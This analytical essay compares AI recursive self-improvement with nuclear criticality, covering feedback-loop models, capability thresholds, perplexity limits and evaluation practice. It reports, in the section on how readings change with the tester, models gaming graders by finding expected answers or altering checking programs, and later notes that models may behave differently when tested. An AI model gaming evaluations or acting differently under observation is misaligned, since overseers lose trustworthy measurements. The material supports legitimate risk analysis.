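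Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give the nuclear comparison its fullest treatment in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Enrico Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, in 1942 by stacking 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide under the stands of a university sports ground, with no containment building. On 2 December Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. The multiplication factor k had reached 1.0006. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold rise, before Fermi shut the pile down.

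Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone without a theory of fission would have learned little from the smaller piles, which were only a bit warm, and might have left the big one running overnight. They also argue that Fermi's team avoided disaster because they could calculate what the pile would do, and that rules and inspectors could not have replaced those calculations. They concede that Fermi could have been wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test understood most of the physics but still got three times the expected yield, because they had treated one form of lithium as inert. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model his pile.

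The analogy concerns a single pile of nuclear material, which does almost nothing as people add to it and then reacts far faster than they can act. Readers often confuse this threshold with the size of the explosion, but *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), published by the research group AI Impacts, separates the two. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. That jump came from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy, which has no obvious counterpart in AI, so the history of bomb yields is no evidence that AI will advance abruptly.

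### The narrow band in which operators can act

Fermi had time to watch his pile because a small share of the neutrons from uranium fission come out late. More than 99 per cent come out immediately, and in a graphite pile one of these prompt neutrons causes the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. The other 0.65 per cent, called delayed neutrons, come from fragments of the split nucleus that take between a fraction of a second and about a minute to decay, with an average of about 13 seconds.

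At a k of 1.0006, fissions increase by 0.06 per cent each generation, so they double in about 1,150 generations. If all the neutrons were prompt, that would take little more than a second. But below a k of about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the reaction by themselves, so its growth depends on the delayed ones. These lengthen the average generation to nearly a tenth of a second, and a doubling then takes around 100 seconds, close to what Fermi's team saw.

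Above 1.0065 the reaction no longer needs the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply many times in a second. In 1961 a crew member at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, pulled a control rod too far out by hand. The reactor passed this point and exploded, killing all three men present. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the gap of 0.65 per cent as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes. Such an explosion is a burst of steam and molten metal, far smaller than a bomb, but it happens too fast for operators to respond.

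Reactors have a narrow range of known width in which the reaction grows slowly enough for people and machinery to control it. Whether an AI self-improvement loop has such a range depends on how long each improvement takes to lead to better research.

### The exact counterpart of k

Economists who study innovation model the loop with an equation. The yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is research effort. When A doubles, a developer needs half the compute to reach the same ability.

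The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. At λ = 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same machines. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. Computer chips are the standard example. Keeping their density doubling on schedule took about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

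While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, better algorithms let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). If the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1, growth accelerates with no new chips or staff, because each improvement more than offsets the extra difficulty of the next.

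Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes four months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how far A has grown at three values of λ.

| λ, with β = 1 | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Growth after 1 year | After 2 years | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 6-fold | 18-fold | 29-fold |
| 1.0 | The same | 8-fold | 64-fold | 180-fold |
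| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 12-fold | 1,800-fold | 47 million-fold |

The three cases are hard to tell apart after a year because measurements of algorithmic progress are rough, but by thirty months they differ widely.

The counterpart of k is r. A chain reaction with k below 1 dies out, but AI research with r below 1 keeps making progress at a falling rate. Above 1, a chain reaction grows exponentially with a constant doubling time, whereas in AI research each doubling would take less time than the last. A limit that kept r below 1 would therefore prevent runaway acceleration, but AI could still become dangerous.

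AI progress can speed up sharply for a time without a critical mass. Suppose λ is 0.7, well below the critical value, and a developer whose AI can do all the research multiplies its effort a hundredfold by running many copies. Progress speeds up 25 times, since 100^0.7 is about 25, and the first doubling of A takes five days instead of four months. Later doublings take longer, but A doubles fifteen times in about seventeen months before progress returns to its original speed. At the old pace, it would have doubled four times. This calculation probably overstates the speedup, because it assumes that experiments never have to wait for chips.

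### Why the formula breaks off early

At λ = 1.2 the doublings sum to 4/(1 − 0.87), or about 31 months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. No real system would follow it to the end, because each turn of the loop takes time to train the new model, test it and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvements become, unless the generations of feedback shrink towards zero length. If no doubling can take less than a month, the λ = 1.2 case reaches that floor after ten doublings, in the twenty-fourth month, with A about 1,000 times higher. A then doubles once a month.

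Ideas may also get harder to find more quickly than the formula assumes, and the gains may depend on things that AI research does not supply, such as chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes runaway cases, but also cases in which AI only multiplies the speed of progress or the gains quickly die out.

A bomb's chain reaction doesn't follow its formula to the end either. The Nagasaki bomb fissioned only about one of its six kilograms of plutonium before the metal flew apart. So we can't infer much about how much a process will do before it stops from the fact that it must stop somewhere.

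In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences builds these delays into a model. He defines a number that compares how strongly an improvement raises later research productivity with how fast research gets harder. The effect on productivity depends on how much of the improvement survives testing, training and deployment. In the simple case above, where AI does all the research and all its gains survive, his number equals r.

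He finds that money and staff can speed up progress without changing his number, and that the length of the development cycle limits how fast gains can compound. In each cycle, a small gain can multiply by at most his number. If the number is 1.2, a gain takes almost two years to double with a six-month cycle and under four months with a one-month cycle. The cycle slows growth in AI roughly as delayed neutrons slow it in a reactor, but developers compete to shorten the cycle, whereas nuclear decay fixes the neutrons' delay.

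Burtsev also simulates cases where the difficulty of research rises without bound as a given approach nears its limits. The loop then goes critical only temporarily. In his weaker supercritical case, it drops below criticality well before AI reaches human-level ability, but the step from human-level AI to superintelligence still shortens from 72 years to 12. In a case that never goes critical, the same step shortens to 53 years. He chose the inputs to illustrate the possibilities, so the years are not forecasts.

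### What has anyone measured?

The most careful attempt to quantify the loop is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and multiply three quantities. If the product exceeds 1, the loop sustains itself.

The first quantity, the return to research, is the r of the simple model. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling yearly and research effort has grown at roughly the same rate, which puts r at about 1, the threshold. The second quantity links efficiency to ability, with each doubling of efficiency adding about 4.5 points to the index. The third is how much each extra point raises research effort. There is almost no direct evidence for it, so the economists calculated the value needed to reach the threshold. Each doubling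 of efficiency would have to double research effort, so each extra point would have to raise effort by about 15 per cent.

To compare the real figure with 15 per cent, the economists took two models sixteen points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. More recently, Anthropic engineers estimated their own speed-up at fourfold, or 9 per cent a point over the sixteen points. The economists think fourfold is very likely too high. Even at fourfold, doubling efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5 times, and the loop's strength would be 0.56.

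That answer is less secure than it looks, because the estimates of algorithmic progress disagree. The economists cite Gundlach's group for 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs and a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold a year when later stages of development count too. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. Their method gives these results for the combinations:

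| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Loop strength if AI speeds research up 2-fold | If 4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Five of the six cells are below 1, and the sixth combines the highest published rate with a speed-up that the economists doubt. But informed people have proposed both 4-fold and 10-fold, and together these numbers reverse the finding. The averages also don't show a trend. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the latest index points are worth more than the earlier ones, the current strength is above the average. In a 2026 note for METR, a research group that tests AI capabilities, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long, rapid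 acceleration.

Forecasts of r for when AI takes over the research are no more precise. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software progress could keep accelerating even if hardware stayed constant. In a companion study that same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If estimates of uranium's critical mass were that uncertain, an amount thought to be safe might be enough for an explosive chain reaction.

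Companies also publish the share of research that their models do. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1 per cent in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share does not measure how much faster research is going. If the models did their 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. This fits with Anthropic's conclusion, when it released Claude Opus 5.5 that September, that it had seen no sustained twofold acceleration. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would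 mean that the growing share includes little of the difficult work.

It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on that, because the speed-up grows slowly at first and then abruptly. It is 1.35 times at a share of 26 per cent, twice at 50 and ten times at 90. A share that rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months could pass through the slow part of the curve quickly, or it could stall because the remaining tasks are the ones AI does badly.

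### The September 2026 warning

On 28 September 2026, twenty-two researchers published a joint warning in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark had already estimated a 60 per cent chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Earlier that month, Pachocki had written that self-improvement without human intervention was not far off and called for "extreme caution", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026).

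They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that packs years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for ability that becomes infinite in finite time, which nobody literally expects. The looser definition is more useful to a regulator, since the hundredfold workforce in the earlier example would meet it with r at only 0.7. InfoCom reports that the group thinks full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced models.

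According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă*, Chan and colleagues regard the evidence that software progress alone could cause an intelligence explosion as preliminary. They say a shortage of hardware, research tasks that resist automation, or diminishing returns could prevent one. Their uncertainty is informative because some of them work at the companies with the best data, though they may also be readier than most to expect the technology they build to be momentous. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 25 researchers at AI companies and universities disagreed on whether an explosion is possible and when it would happen.

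One of their proposals is a limit on how fast capabilities may rise, which avoids having to say what level is dangerous. Reactor safety systems likewise monitor how quickly power is doubling as well as how high it is, and shut the reactor down if the doubling time gets too short. For AI, though, Burtsev shows that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A developer that buys more chips can progress quickly with a weak loop, and a loop that has just gone critical looks like ordinary progress for a time. A speed limit would still restrain both, and rapid progress is worth restraining whatever its cause.

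### Reasons the loop might stall

Even a loop with a strength above 1 might produce only a spurt. In a simple case from Cunningham and colleagues, half of training costs come from one process and half from another, and AI can improve only the first. If AI makes the first process free, total cost falls by half, and AI can reduce it no further. Some processes also have a ceiling. Code that already uses half of what the chips can do can become at most twice as efficient.

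Chips may be the tightest constraint on a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI estimated that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. More AI researchers would generate more ideas, but they would have to test them on the same chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Gundlach's team, however, found that most measured progress came from methods that bring gains at large scale, which led Cunningham and colleagues to suggest that new algorithms may help only developers who keep adding compute. In that case, the loop would gradually stop on fixed hardware, and a cap on compute would limit it. Otherwise, the cap would slow the loop without stopping it.

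Outside the software loop, money can speed up progress. Better models earn revenue, which buys more chips, so a developer whose software loop is below 1 could still accelerate by combining better software with more chips. This larger loop can run only as fast as companies can build power stations and factories, and governments can see that construction.

A further objection is that AI could become excellent at AI research and remain mediocre at other work. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of them, and that the only source of general problems is slow, expensive contact with the real world. An AI confined to a data centre would improve at whatever it can check there. Cunningham and colleagues model the same possibility as "narrow" acceleration and consider it likelier in the near term than broad acceleration,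 with the gains concentrated in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can verify. This is reassuring about general superintelligence but much less so about computer attacks, where success is also easy to verify.

### Where the comparison with critical mass fails

A physicist can calculate the critical mass of a plutonium sphere from a few measured quantities: how many neutrons a fission releases, how likely a neutron is to split a nucleus or escape it, and how dense the metal is. Laboratories measured these separately, and the calculation works for shapes nobody has built. Fermi's team could also check their calculations on small piles first. For AI, economists fit the exponents λ and β to past data on research done by humans. Burtsev acknowledges that direct evidence is not yet enough to determine the main inputs to his model. Researchers have no theory for calculating, from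 the design of a training run, the point at which the resulting model could take over research.

AI also has more than one danger point. Helping an untrained person make a pathogen requires specific knowledge and patience in answering questions. Breaking into a power company's computers requires other skills, and neither ability is related to speeding up AI research. Developers therefore set separate capability thresholds for biology, cyber attacks and AI research, and a model may pass them in any order. Only the research threshold resembles a critical mass, because the others involve no feedback. For example, helping with one pathogen does not make a model better at helping with the next.

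Arrangement matters for AI as it does for fissile metal. A model becomes more capable when a developer gives it tools, a way to keep notes or the chance to work in teams. The number of copies matters too. Weights that amount to a handful of researchers on sixteen chips amount to a large institute on 250,000, and Aguirre's second limit, on running speed, addresses this. But physicists can recalculate the critical mass for each arrangement, while developers have to test a model with new tools to find out what it can do.

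Workers who store plutonium keep the pieces apart because two pieces that are safe separately can exchange neutrons and become critical together. Burtsev derives the same result for laboratories. Suppose that two companies each have a loop strength of 0.7 alone, and that improvements made at the other company add 0.4 through papers, staff who change jobs or open models. The pair then has a strength of 1.1, but a regulator that tested each company separately would pass both because each is below 1.

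### Setting a limit below an unknown point

Yudkowsky and Soares address this uncertainty in an imagined dialogue beside a mysterious pile of warm bricks. One speaker sees no reason to worry as long as scientists can't agree where the dangerous point lies. The other replies that when many of those scientists fear an explosion, failing to locate the point should worry people more, and that the sensible course is to stop adding bricks. Disagreement about where the point lies is indeed a poor reason for confidence, but the reply depends on such a point existing. The bricks in the story are warming themselves, which shows that some chain reaction is under way. The evidence for one in AI is weaker so far, and a loop strength of 0.56 means there is feedback but no chain reaction.

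People can set a safe limit without knowing the exact danger point, and nuclear workers do so every day. Fuel plants commonly limit each batch to at most 45 per cent of the critical mass, so that a double batch loaded by mistake is still below it. This margin covers handling errors but not ignorance of the critical mass, which has to be determined separately.

Experience with AI can provide some of the evidence that theory doesn't. Since 2023, millions of people have used GPT-4-class models, giving them tools and running them in large numbers, and no runaway loop has started. That is good evidence that training at about 2 × 10^25 operations with 2022 methods does not reach the danger point. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 is a twentieth of that, and people can defend a limit in this region without knowing where the critical capability lies. But the evidence covers only the methods and tools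 people have tried, so it is a weak guide to what the same number of operations will produce in 2030.

Better algorithms shrink the safety margin under any fixed cap on compute, because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose the danger point is 10^28 operations today and governments set the limit at 10^26, a hundred times lower. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the margin will be gone in a little over four years. If it falls by a factor of six, the margin will last about two and a half years. Even if governments kept lowering the limit, nobody would know how much of the margin remained.

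A wide margin stops developers from building some systems that would have been safe. People who think r will stay well below 1 see no benefit in return, while people who put it near 1.2 think the loss is small compared with the risk. Evidence about r would narrow this disagreement, and AI companies hold most of that evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for three things that they could publish without revealing their methods: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running models, and how many of their technical advances AI produces.

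## Measuring how close a system is to the limit

A crew loading a reactor for the first time can watch it approach criticality, so they don't need to know beforehand exactly how much fuel that will take. They put a neutron source beside the fuel and count neutrons. While k is below 1, the fuel multiplies the source's output by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 times at a k of 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. This effect is called subcritical multiplication, and the rising count warns the crew before the reaction can sustain itself.

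Crews plot the inverse of the count against the fuel they have added, because a line that falls to zero is easier to extend than a curve that climbs to infinity. Suppose the source alone gives 20 counts a second, 30 fuel rods raise the count to 40, and 45 rods raise it to 80. Dividing the first count by each later one gives 0.5 and 0.25, and a straight line through these points reaches zero at 60 rods. The crew is then 15 rods short of the estimated limit. A common rule lets them add at most half of the remaining fuel, here seven rods, before they count again and redraw the line.

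Real readings are less neat. A detector too close to the source registers mostly the source's own neutrons, so extrapolating from its counts can overestimate how many rods the reactor needs to go critical. This error is dangerous because the reactor can then go critical sooner than the crew expects. The count also takes longer to settle as k nears 1, so a hurried crew may read it too early. But the method is old and reliable. Fermi's team measured their pile as they stacked it, and when they finished the fifty-seventh layer on the night of 1 December 1942, they knew it would go critical once they pulled out the control rods.

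The method works because theory predicts the reading at the limit, an inverse count of zero, before anyone reaches it. Any competent crew with a counter will also get much the same answer. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see this as a general strength of nuclear verification. For example, inspectors under the INF Treaty used neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They argue that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens, and that research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

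### Perplexity as a neutron count

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which comes close to such a reading. The first and largest phase of training teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model does this on text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published values for the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wants developers to agree on a value that none of their models will go below until they have better ways of monitoring them.

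OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on its own internal code. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 37 per cent. The table converts the other values the same way.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
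| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A run of new mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet reached when OpenAI published |

A limit on perplexity would have a large advantage over a cap on compute because it would apply to the result, whatever went into it, while better algorithms weaken a compute cap. Developers can also estimate perplexity in advance, since it falls fairly predictably as training runs grow. In 2023, OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's perplexity from much smaller runs, similar to how a reactor crew uses its plot.

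Unlike the reactor crew, OpenAI doesn't know where on the scale the danger lies. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected reactions to the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). One was Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

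Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. By Mowshowitz's reading of the published graph, GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering.

Part of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects measured progress to slow as models approach the floor, and each small improvement in perplexity to bring a larger gain in ability. A neutron count, by contrast, becomes more sensitive near the limit. Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because they train on different text and divide it into tokens differently. A common limit would need a common test text that every company had kept out of its training data.

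The measure is still useful. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural quantity to build limits around, and Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to publish its figures, even if at first people can compare only models from the same company. Such a record could show that a developer was speeding up, but not how far it was from a particular danger.

### Tests and company thresholds

Developers test directly for particular dangers. A capability evaluation may be a set of exam questions, a task the model must complete on a computer, or a trial in which people attempt something with and without the model's help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies call for tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, usually before release, during training and after release. The policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate.

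OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. Unlike in nuclear physics, "Critical" here does not refer to a chain reaction. When a model reaches High, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. When a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if the company has no plan to release it.

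Proving that a model has an ability is easier than proving that it lacks one. A single break-in to a well-defended browser proves that the model can do it, but if the model fails, testers have to judge whether it lacks the ability or would have succeeded with better instructions, more tools or another hundred attempts. Companies therefore often conclude only that they cannot rule the ability out.

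OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of autumn 2026, had reached the Critical level for computer attacks. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced its conclusion on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), saying it had reached it "last night" based on expert opinions and tests over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

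Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and the company also worried that Astra had seen the material during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The flaws had all become public between June and August. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that were not yet public.

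Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Its browser attack started when someone opened a web file, escaped the closed-off area where the browser runs such files, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These results leave little doubt about what Astra could do. Placing it above the threshold still took judgement, because the definition requires "many" critical systems and someone had to decide that these examples were enough. The warning also came later than it would in a reactor. A reactor crew takes measurements while the fuel still cannot sustain a reaction, but OpenAI was testing a model that could probably already do what the threshold describes. OpenAI had an earlier signal in February, when it first treated a model as High, but that gave no indication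 that Critical was about seven months away.

Because of the designation, OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A threshold set too low can therefore disrupt legitimate work, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid one.

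A model's ability to help with biological weapons is much harder to test than its cyber abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold, which concerned help for people with basic technical training. In one trial, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the danger for earlier models but said it could no longer do so.

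Testers can check whether an exploit works by running it on a spare computer. The equivalent test in biology would be to give novices a model and see whether they produced a working weapon, which nobody can responsibly do. Testers instead use substitutes such as written plans, harmless laboratory procedures and questions that experts find hard. The verdict on a biological threshold can therefore stay at "cannot rule out" indefinitely, whereas for Astra that verdict lasted less than a month.

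### Steady trends and outside testers

Supporters of thresholds can point out that AI abilities, taken together, have grown at a fairly regular pace. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the estimated length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task took skilled people. The original series showed the horizon doubling about every four months. In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. The best models, including Astra, had a horizon of about one working week, which was still doubling every 3.6 months, according to The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

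If that pace held, models would go from week-long to month-long tasks in about seven months. A regulator concerned with month-long tasks could plan around that date. Planning would be much harder if the horizon had stayed flat for two years and then jumped.

Outside testers can also check what companies report. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. METR attributed the difference to its use of data from newer,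 unreleased models, which suggests that estimates by outsiders who can test only public models will be out of date.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so the public has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. The report also left in dispute whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who did not say she was speaking for METR as a whole, as writing that it appeared to have done so. With a range of 1.3 to 3, two careful readers could easily disagree.

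### How readings change with the tester

METR's new tasks replaced a set that had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. In May 2026 METR was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable for this reason. A reactor instrument can also run off its scale, but operators switch to a less sensitive range in seconds. To extend its range, METR had to find long tasks, either pay people to do them or estimate how long they would take, and check that computers could grade the results.

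Cheating made the measurements less reliable. Some models pass a test by exploiting the way it is graded, such as by finding the expected answer in a file or altering the program that checks their work. METR had to decide whether to count such attempts as failures, successes or neither. Depending on the choice, one model's time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. Each choice is defensible, because a model that cheats has not done the task, but finding a way round the grader is a skill that matters for computer security.

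The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can see, which tools it has and what it remembers between steps. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. In September 2026 the foundation scored Astra at 62.7 per cent with its standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between models, but the higher one is more relevant for safety because an attacker would use whichever harness worked best.

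Averages can hide weak points as well as strong ones. The title of METR's report on the new tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continues "and are getting harder to measure". Some of the tasks required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than in tests, and that the gap is growing.

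Naam's criticism suggests that tests exaggerate what AI can do, while the harness results suggest that they may understate it. Both can be true, because ordinary staff doing messy work get less out of a model than its score implies, while a determined specialist may get more, and a misuse threshold depends on what the specialist can get out of it.

Tests also find only what testers look for. In July 2026 OpenAI let some staff use a model built for long tasks and saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access and turned the failures into new tests, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. OpenAI had also been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results. The perplexity curve would not have predicted this sudden ability.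 Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

### How much room to leave between tests

A developer that cannot locate the limit precisely can stop well short of it. Google DeepMind, for example, has "alert thresholds" that lead senior bodies to review its response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). These thresholds are meant to be low enough that a model that reaches one cannot get to the dangerous level before the next round of tests.

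How low depends on how often the tests take place. OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new connections to other software raise the risk. The table shows how much task length would grow between tests at three doubling times. The fastest, 89 days, is METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024.

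| Task length doubles every | Growth with tests every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.3-fold |

Suppose a developer wants to stop before its models can complete 40-hour tasks. If it tests every six months, it has to stop at about 14 hours if the length of task its models can complete doubles every four months, and at a little under 10 hours if it doubles every 89 days. Monthly tests would let it go beyond 30 hours in either case, provided the tests are accurate.

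Measurements of AI capability are far less accurate than these margins require. METR gave three figures for a single model, depending on how it counted cheating, and the highest was about 25 times the lowest. That is a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months a doubling. To allow for an error that large, the alarm for 40-hour tasks would have to be set below two hours.

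Earlier company policies tied tests to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first framework required tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, allowed a fourfold rise between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred the tighter rule because in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had fully emerged within a fivefold rise in compute. Another ability might therefore emerge within a threefold rise.

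If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithms improve threefold, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. It then doubles about every 100 days and grows about 3.5 times in six months, which is enough for a new ability to appear between two tests. By comparison, the reactor crew in the earlier example, with 45 rods loaded, would add only seven more before counting again.

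Improvements made after a test can use up the margin without any new large training run. Davidson's team found that a single later improvement often helped as much as training with five times the compute, which is nearly eight months of progress at the twelvefold rate. Users also have more time and imagination than any team of testers. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that even skilled testers can't draw out everything the internet will find after release, so companies have to allow for this when they set their thresholds. When a new technique appears, a company can at least test its model again and, if it has not published the weights, restrict it.

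### Making the operator prove the margin

In addition to instruments, reactor regulators rely on a detailed argument that the plant will be safe, which the operator must produce and the regulator must accept before start-up. British regulators call this a safety case, and American ones usually call it a safety analysis. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

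The American company Last Energy has been going through this process with a small pilot reactor in Texas. The US Department of Energy approved a preliminary safety analysis in May 2026 and the full one in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis*. The full analysis details how the company will operate the reactor and its site safely. Last Energy must still pass a readiness review before the department can authorise start-up.

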